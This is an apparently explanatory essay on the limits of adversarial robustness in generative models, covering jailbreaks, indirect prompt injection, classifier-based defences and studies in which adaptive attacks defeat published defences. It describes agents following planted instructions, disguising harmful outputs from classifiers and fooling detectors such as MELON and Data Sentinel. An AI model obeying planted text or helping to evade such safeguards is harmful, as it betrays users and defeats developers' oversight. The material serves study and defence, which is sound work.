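# The limits of adversarial robustness in generative AI models

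## What would it mean for a generative model to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to behave as its developer intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the subject through attacks on spam filters in 2004 and the work of two groups that, in 2013, independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network mislabel it. Those systems chose a label from a list, whereas a generative model produces text, images, code or actions, and its developer usually wants it to withhold some of what it could produce. Most research on the robustness of generative models concerns large language models (LLMs), which produce text, and increasingly agents, which are generative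 models that use tools and act over several steps.

Two kinds of attack matter most. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a school offers an AI homework tutor that is meant never to give final answers. A pupil asks it for a short story in which a teacher reads the answer aloud, and the tutor writes it. The pupil is the attacker, and the victim is the developer or school whose rule the pupil got around. If the model was meant to refuse something dangerous, the victims would be members of the public who never used the system.

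In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read three restaurants' websites and pick one for dinner. One restaurant has hidden a line in its page telling any AI reader to rank it first, and the assistant does so. The attack can work because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, which violate the user's intent, from jailbreaks, which violate the model designer's. Vassilev and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to some instructions that users type themselves, so they call the third-party kind "indirect."

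### Average case and worst case

The usual way to judge a model is by its average performance on ordinary inputs:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is the right answer for it. $D$ is the distribution of ordinary input-answer pairs, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how bad the model's answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or the average over pairs drawn from $D$. $R_{\text{avg}}$ is therefore the expected loss when nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail.

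Worst-case robustness puts an opponent inside the brackets:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The new symbols are $\delta$, a change the attacker makes to the input, and $S$, the set of allowed changes. For each ordinary input, the attacker picks the allowed change that does the most damage ($\max$), and the formula averages the results. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) calls this average the adversarial risk. In adversarial training, developers look for the $\theta$ that makes this risk as small as possible.

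The average loss and the worst-case loss can be far apart. In a made-up example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, with a loss of 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. If it mislabels 20 of them, the average loss is 0.02. If an attacker can find a permitted change that produces a wrong label for 600 of them, the worst-case loss is 0.6. The worst-case loss can never be lower than the average loss as long as $S$ includes the option of changing nothing.

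Measured robustness depends on $S$, the set of changes the attacker may make. Image research typically lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, so that the picture looks much the same to a person. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the formula measures robustness only to the chosen class of changes. A model with an excellent score against faint pixel noise may have no robustness to a sticker.

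The difference between the two formulas matters in the debate over whether generative models are getting safer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. They add that the field's weak evaluations make both kinds of progress hard to track.

### What the formula lacks for generative models

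A natural adaptation to jailbreaks would look like this:

$$\max_{p \in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim M_\theta(p)}\big[H(r)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of prompts the attacker may send, $M_\theta(p)$ is the distribution of responses that the model might give to prompt $p$, $r$ is one such response, and $H$ scores how harmful it is. The formula averages over responses because a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as one reason why a successful attack is hard to define, because the evaluator has to compare whole distributions of possible responses. That comparison is laborious but possible, whereas nobody knows how to specify $P$ or $H$.

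$P$ is very large and has no sensible boundary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are $10^{100}$ different texts only 20 pieces long, and real prompts can run to many thousands. The size would be tolerable if $P$ could be bounded as it is for images. An attacker who alters an image must stay close to the original, because turning a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. But a dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the prompt looked like, so, as Rando and colleagues observe, there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always leave the attacker unbounded. The attacker can use role-play, very long inputs, strings of gibberish or slow persuasion over many turns. Prompt injection is also unbounded, since any text that an outsider controls may carry the attack.

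$H$ is no better defined. Early studies searched the response for certain phrases. Later ones mostly use another LLM, a "judge", to decide whether the response is harmful, which still leaves harm undefined. Rando and colleagues list several problems with evaluating harm. Many judges count any response that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge, and a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can earn a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful responses. Using people without expertise doesn't solve the problem, since they cannot tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Even a response that plainly contains harmful text can be hard to classify, because a user who pasted in the text and asked the model to repeat it has learned nothing new. Prompt injection is easier to evaluate,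 because whether an agent sent an email that its user never asked for, for example, is a matter of fact.

Some researchers think the open-ended formulation makes the defender's job simpler, because a language model only has to always avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must say "cat" for all cats and for nothing else. Rando and colleagues report this view but reply that dangerous knowledge can be phrased in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own. I find their reply hard to answer, because a rule against an output has to describe that output.

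### What a test assumes about the attacker

No one can search all of $P$, so every test uses a particular attacker instead. Its result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change, what resources they may use and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and, only for generative models, enabling misuse.

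Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can calculate which small change to an input would move the output in the desired direction. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further separate black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for each possible next word-piece from those who see only the finished text, as most chatbot users do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access and can also retrain it to stop refusing. The distinction between white-box and black-box access is not strict, because attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones. Testers also use white-box attacks on systems whose real attackers would never have such access, to get closer to the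 worst case.

A static attack stays the same whatever the defence does. Typically the tester runs a collection of published attack texts and counts how many get past the defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence and revises it according to how that defence responds. Nasr and colleagues do not count running someone else's attack program unaltered as adaptive, however much computation it uses.

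Most tests report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of forbidden goals that the attacker reaches. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once per goal, the rate is 2% by the first measure, because 100 of 5,000 attempts succeed, and 100% by the second.

### Shift without an opponent, and with one

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can happen without anyone trying to make the system fail. For example, a company might train a support assistant on questions from Canada, then open an office in Portugal and find that the assistant handles Portuguese badly, even though the new customers want it to work.

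Under adversarial pressure, inputs change in response to the defence itself. Suppose a model's refusal training consists mostly of English examples. A user who meets a refusal in English has a motive to try again in a language that the model understands but that its safety training barely covered. Vassilev and colleagues describe a class of jailbreaks that work this way, using inputs that fall outside the distribution of the model's safety training but within that of its general training. Attackers keep using the inputs that succeed, which shifts the input distribution towards the areas where the defence is weakest. If the developer then adds the successful attacks to the training data, attackers start searching for weaknesses in the updated defence.

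The difference between ordinary distribution shift and adversarial pressure affects how test results should be interpreted. Under ordinary shift, a failure that affects one input in a million stays about that rare until conditions change, but under adversarial pressure that input may be the only one the attacker sends. A test set that predates the defence consists of inputs that attackers now have good reason to abandon. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can also come from the same distribution as the training data, so detecting unfamiliar inputs would not fully solve the problem.

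### The layers of a defence

Developers rarely rely on the model alone to resist attacks. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers block harmful inputs or outputs, but they also block some harmless requests. They are either separate models or detectors that read the main model's internal state. In account monitoring, the provider logs activity across conversations, looks for signs of attack and can ban the user, though often only after the attack has happened. Limits on what an agent may do, such as withholding access to a database or requiring human approval for a sensitive step, don't fix the model's weaknesses but reduce what an attacker can gain from them.

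Anthropic combines classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as layers of defense for its Claude Fable 5 model. Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that LLM-based detectors may share failures with the models they monitor.

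### Three senses of "solved"

Suppose specialists work for a month and find one way to make a model state a forbidden fact that is in every encyclopaedia. Whether the safeguards failed depends on what they were expected to achieve.

In the strictest sense, a model is robust if no allowed input ever produces a forbidden output. The specialists' single successful attack rules this out. No number of failed attacks can establish this kind of robustness, because the next one might work, so it would take a proof. Researchers have proved it for image classifiers, but only against small, bounded changes. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for LLMs while the attacks have no bound and the goal has no formal definition.

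A weaker goal is that no attack is practical. Cryptographers accept this standard, defining security against every attacker within stated computational limits, even though someone with far more computing power than exists could break a good cipher. Nasr and colleagues are willing to apply the same standard to language models, but they say a defence doesn't meet it if a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run AI models) can break it in 24 hours. A looser, economic standard is also defensible, on which a month of specialists' time is a real obstacle to most people. But sometimes only the first attacker has to do that work. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. It has to be discovered only once, and if it leaks, later users need almost no effort to apply it.

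The most modest goal is for successful attacks to do little harm. Anthropic doesn't try to stop users from extracting Claude's standing instructions, and publishes them itself. It has also drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity, which scores a jailbreak zero unless it lets an attacker do more than existing tools allow. The scale gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For agents, the harm also depends on permissions, since an injected order to delete files has no effect on an agent that cannot delete them. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. But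 whether the problem is "solved" in this sense depends on an estimate of harm, which has no exact definition. The estimate can also go out of date, because a jailbreak that extracts nothing of value from one model may extract something valuable from a more capable successor.

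## How much harder have models become to break, and why?

The best public evidence that models have become harder to break comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests about biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the newer one, the team needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks were about equally effective, so the effort needed had risen about fortyfold.

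Timing stopped when the expert had one attack that made the model comply at a high rate with requests the developer had trained it to refuse. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since the measure doesn't account for whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The ratio is also based on only two systems, neither of which AISI names, and a luckier expert might have finished the second test in half the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies calls time-to-break "a pretty rough metric". The second system required an original attack, whereas one already in circulation was enough for the first, and that change is probably more informative than the fortyfold ratio.

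AISI's experts have nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress has also been uneven. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time for biological misuse ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI says that results differ between kinds of harm because companies build some safeguards for a single category, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without hindering ordinary users. Open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any separate classifier,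 and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

This unevenness helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking contradict each other. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day that someone posts a screenshot of the same model producing abusive text.

### How a safety classifier works

AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version.

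The developers start with a "constitution", plain-language rules about what is forbidden and allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list keeps the classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers multiply these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless conversations. Finally, they train smaller or equal-sized language models on all of this to tell harmful content from harmless content. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data, which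 is quicker than collecting real examples.

An input classifier then checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but produces more false positives. Because the checking is continuous, users can see text as it appears instead of waiting for a check on the finished answer.

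### The first round of tests

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five in the full detail of an unguarded model.

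Many of the partial successes exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out answers so long that they matched the grader's checklist. One report seemed to have answers to every question, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this as a failure of the classifier, though a real attacker could still have benefited from the bug.

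The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic and by more on chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. These results don't show that the usable version could withstand thousands of hours of human attack, because people attacked only the strict prototype. The usable version faced a fixed collection of attempts, which is a much easier test.

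In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions. Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, reported that someone passed all eight after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort, though nobody had yet done so with a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. Since Sharma and colleagues found none in their two-month programme, that jailbreak probably came from the public demonstration.

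The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they were worried about novices who need correct help with many steps in a row. They sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and each one needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But an attacker can retry a failed question or look up the missing step elsewhere, so this calculation makes the defence look stronger than it is. Willison's objection matters most for an expert attacker who lacks one piece of information.

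### The successor

When Anthropic's researchers attacked their first design again, they found that judging prompts and answers separately let an attacker disguise a harmful answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. Disguising answers also made the model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack cut its accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

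The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the first design. To reduce this, the team put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the main model's internal state:

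$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers that the main model has computed internally by the time it reaches word-piece $t$. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight in $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability of harm. The main model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 operations per word-piece, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

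The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then blends their raw scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The blend works better than a pair of separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and layers help most when their mistakes differ.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with human attackers. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

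| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computation (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

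Cost clearly fell, but the evidence that robustness improved is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce three or four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about one time in nine. The three later designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the tests also differed, because the designs guarded different models and the team changed the questions and rewards along the way.

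The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but the earlier figure came from a version with different rules and thresholds. When they rebuilt the first design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The two-stage design without the probe had also passed that test in the bounty programme. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean result in a bounty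 programme is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped team would find.

### Engineering, size and reasoning

More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an $R^2$ of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies notes that this trend was nowhere near large enough to explain a fortyfold change. Capability can even help the attacker, because if the main model can process an obscure language and the classifier monitoring it cannot, the attacker and the model can exchange messages in that language undetected.

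AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Sharma and colleagues' results support this. When they replayed a sample of their attackers' queries against several versions of the same system, nearly all of the improvement came from the classifiers. The queries succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had watered down their questions.

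*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, examined the effect of size more systematically. It tested attacks on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. Without safety training, bigger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the task was to judge film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model of about 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size. On a task comparing the lengths of words, size made no visible difference.

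Adversarial training helped much more dependably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, though each example cost more to process, so the total bill was higher. Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Suppose that $D$ is the computation the defender spends on adversarial training and $A$ is the computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. On their charts the relationship is roughly

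$$A = cD^{s}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the model. If $s$ were 1, doubling the defender's spending would double the attacker's. Howe and colleagues found that $s$ was below 1 at every size they studied. With an $s$ of 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled their spending would raise the attacker's costs by only about 41%. The curves did shift in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could win eventually if the shift continues. That is an extrapolation from small classifiers and one family of defences.

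So size seems to help mainly when a developer uses it for defence. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers caught more attacks when the classifiers were larger and when the training data was larger and more varied.

### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether this extra computation made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training the models against any of the attacks.

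Longer reasoning worked well when the rule was clear. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it answer "42". In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these settings, the success rate of an attack of a given strength fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks succeeded less often when the model reasoned very little than when it reasoned slightly more, apparently because it had too little computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

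The benefit of longer reasoning largely disappeared on requests for harmful information. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts quickly found ways to rephrase such requests so that an answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies than to a failure of robustness. They compare the model to a judge who rules better with more time to think but still depends on well-written laws. The comparison is apt, but developers have trouble writing rules against misuse, and an innocent-sounding request can still get an attacker useful information.

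Forty human attackers tried to break o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). Longer reasoning thus roughly doubled the number of attempts needed. This is a modest gain, though it can't be compared directly with AISI's results, which are measured in hours.

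Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the pattern in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using similar tests on 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. It also became better at protecting a secret contained in its instructions. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed, as in OpenAI's tests.

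The complication arises when the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained forbidden material, even if the final answer was clean, and by this measure longer reasoning made the models worse. One model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. Their explanation is simple probability. If each word-piece has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a text of $L$ word-pieces reveals it somewhere is at least

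$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 word-pieces and about 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked password does the same damage wherever it appears, but an agent that considers a planted instruction and then rejects it may have done nothing wrong. Hiding the reasoning removes part of the problem, but Wu and colleagues point out that agents can use tools while they reason, so they can act before reaching a final answer.

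*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) reports experiments in which extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that training had already made robust. Differences in model size did not explain the results. The paper proposes that reasoning helps a model follow a safety rule only if the attacked input is built from components that resemble the model's training data. If so, reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but cannot replace it.

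### Does a longer search mean more security?

Even if all of these measurements are accurate, they may not measure security. The experts still broke the second system, and seven hours is less than a day's work for one person. Better tools can also shorten the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies expects the contest between attackers and defenders to continue, because his team's attacks have grown more sophisticated each time the defences have improved. He thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

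The usual reply is that most security works by making attacks slower and harder. Testing laboratories rate burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open them, and a safe that resists for 30 minutes is very useful if a guard passes every 20. AISI's times also come from specialists, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. Most people who would misuse a model are not specialists, and many of them will give up.

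I think the reply succeeds for models that a company hosts itself, but only if the developer acts as the guard, by noticing the seven-hour search or repairing the weakness before the method spreads. A universal jailbreak works for everyone until the developer fixes it, whereas breaking into one safe does not open others of the same make. An open-weight model has no such guard, because the attacker can work undisturbed on a private copy.

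AISI makes the more limited case that safeguards delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the leading companies' models have today will later appear in models with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the ability but malicious users cannot yet easily obtain it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. AISI cites outside estimates from 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, a rough guide to how long the buffer might last if no jailbreak spreads first.

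## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail when the attacker adapts?

When a safeguard stopped AISI's experts, they could change their approach until something worked. Researchers who publish a new defence usually give it an easier test, using either a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of them.

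Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their paper in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose defences that work in different ways, from a few sentences added to a prompt to Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter.

### How the attackers adapted

The tests assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers commonly assume this, because a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. In some tests the attacker could see the model's parameters, and in others only its text and actions, sometimes with a filter's confidence score.

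Every attack repeated a cycle of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, selecting the best and using the results to revise the search. A restaurant owner who wanted an AI assistant to recommend his restaurant could do this by hand. He would write several versions of a hidden line for his website, ask the assistant for a recommendation with each, keep the versions that moved his restaurant up the list, and write new ones based on those. If he could see only whether his restaurant came first, and it never did, he couldn't tell which versions were closer to working. In one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues had a language model grade failed attempts from 1 to 10 so that the search could build on the ones that came closest to succeeding.

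That attack was a search program that used a language model to rewrite promising candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another attack used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model itself to improve with practice. People also attacked some of the defences in a public competition. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges make mistakes.

### The results

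The search program attacked eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, such as handling email and calendars, and encounters planted instructions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, under both the benchmark's own fixed attack and the adaptive search. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table lists another model.

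| Type | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added defence | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign (a retrained Llama 3.3 70B) | 5% | 96% | not applicable | 73% |
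| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on this benchmark. Nasr and colleagues quote a rate of 1% for Spotlighting under the fixed attack, but that figure comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which was already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting was barely better than no defence, even against the fixed attack.

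The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so even a useless filter would have received a perfect score when tested on that model. Yet the adaptive search beat the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences. The same defence can look strong or weak depending on the model, and Spotlighting's figure was 99% on Gemini but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defences on different benchmarks because they followed each developer's own evaluation procedure, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. The definition of success also varied, from making the model print a fixed phrase to getting it to accurately answer a question other than the user's.

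### Which assumptions failed

Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the prompt without changing the model. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task. But an attacker can present the planted task as a necessary step in the user's task, so focusing on the user's request can lead the model to carry out the planted task. RPO, a third prompting defence, targets jailbreaks with an instruction that its developers optimised against known attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

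Developers who train a model on known attacks expect it to learn to resist new ones too. Circuit Breakers applies this idea to jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign apply it to prompt injection. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, mostly by imitating the system's own instructions. Results on image models had suggested that this would happen. Adversarial training gave those models meaningful robustness only when the training program kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against attacks of the same kind.

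The filters are separate safety classifiers, and their developers assume that malicious text looks malicious, which is not always true. A note asking an assistant to email a colleague may be an attack in one office and routine in another, and a filter given only the note cannot distinguish the two. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless text. With PIGuard, which resisted best, at 71%, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

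Some defences rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. This assumes that any text able to divert the main model will also disrupt the detector. The attacker found text that let the detector repeat its word but still changed the main model's task from judging a message's sentiment to classifying it as spam or not. The text redefined the terms of the task rather than openly replacing it.

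MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes that action to the untrusted text. This assumes that a planted instruction has the same effect both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the attack search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. When the search was given full details of MELON, it found instructions whose effect depended on the agent's task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

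He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trace these failures to a common mistake. Each defence looks for signs of an injection in the untrusted text. In simplified notation, it blocks a text $o$ if

$$\phi(o) \in B$$

where $\phi(o)$ stands for the features of the text that the defence examines, such as its wording or its effect on a detector, and $B$ is the set of feature values it treats as suspicious. The attacker needs another text, $o'$, that has the same effect on the agent but whose features lie outside $B$. A fixed test only establishes whether the texts on a list fall inside $B$. The user's request, which the attacker cannot change, appears nowhere in the rule, so the defence never checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for.

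He and colleagues also retested seven defences on smaller models and found a narrower gap. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases may account for part of the difference.

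### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for getting an agent to carry out a planted task, and they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

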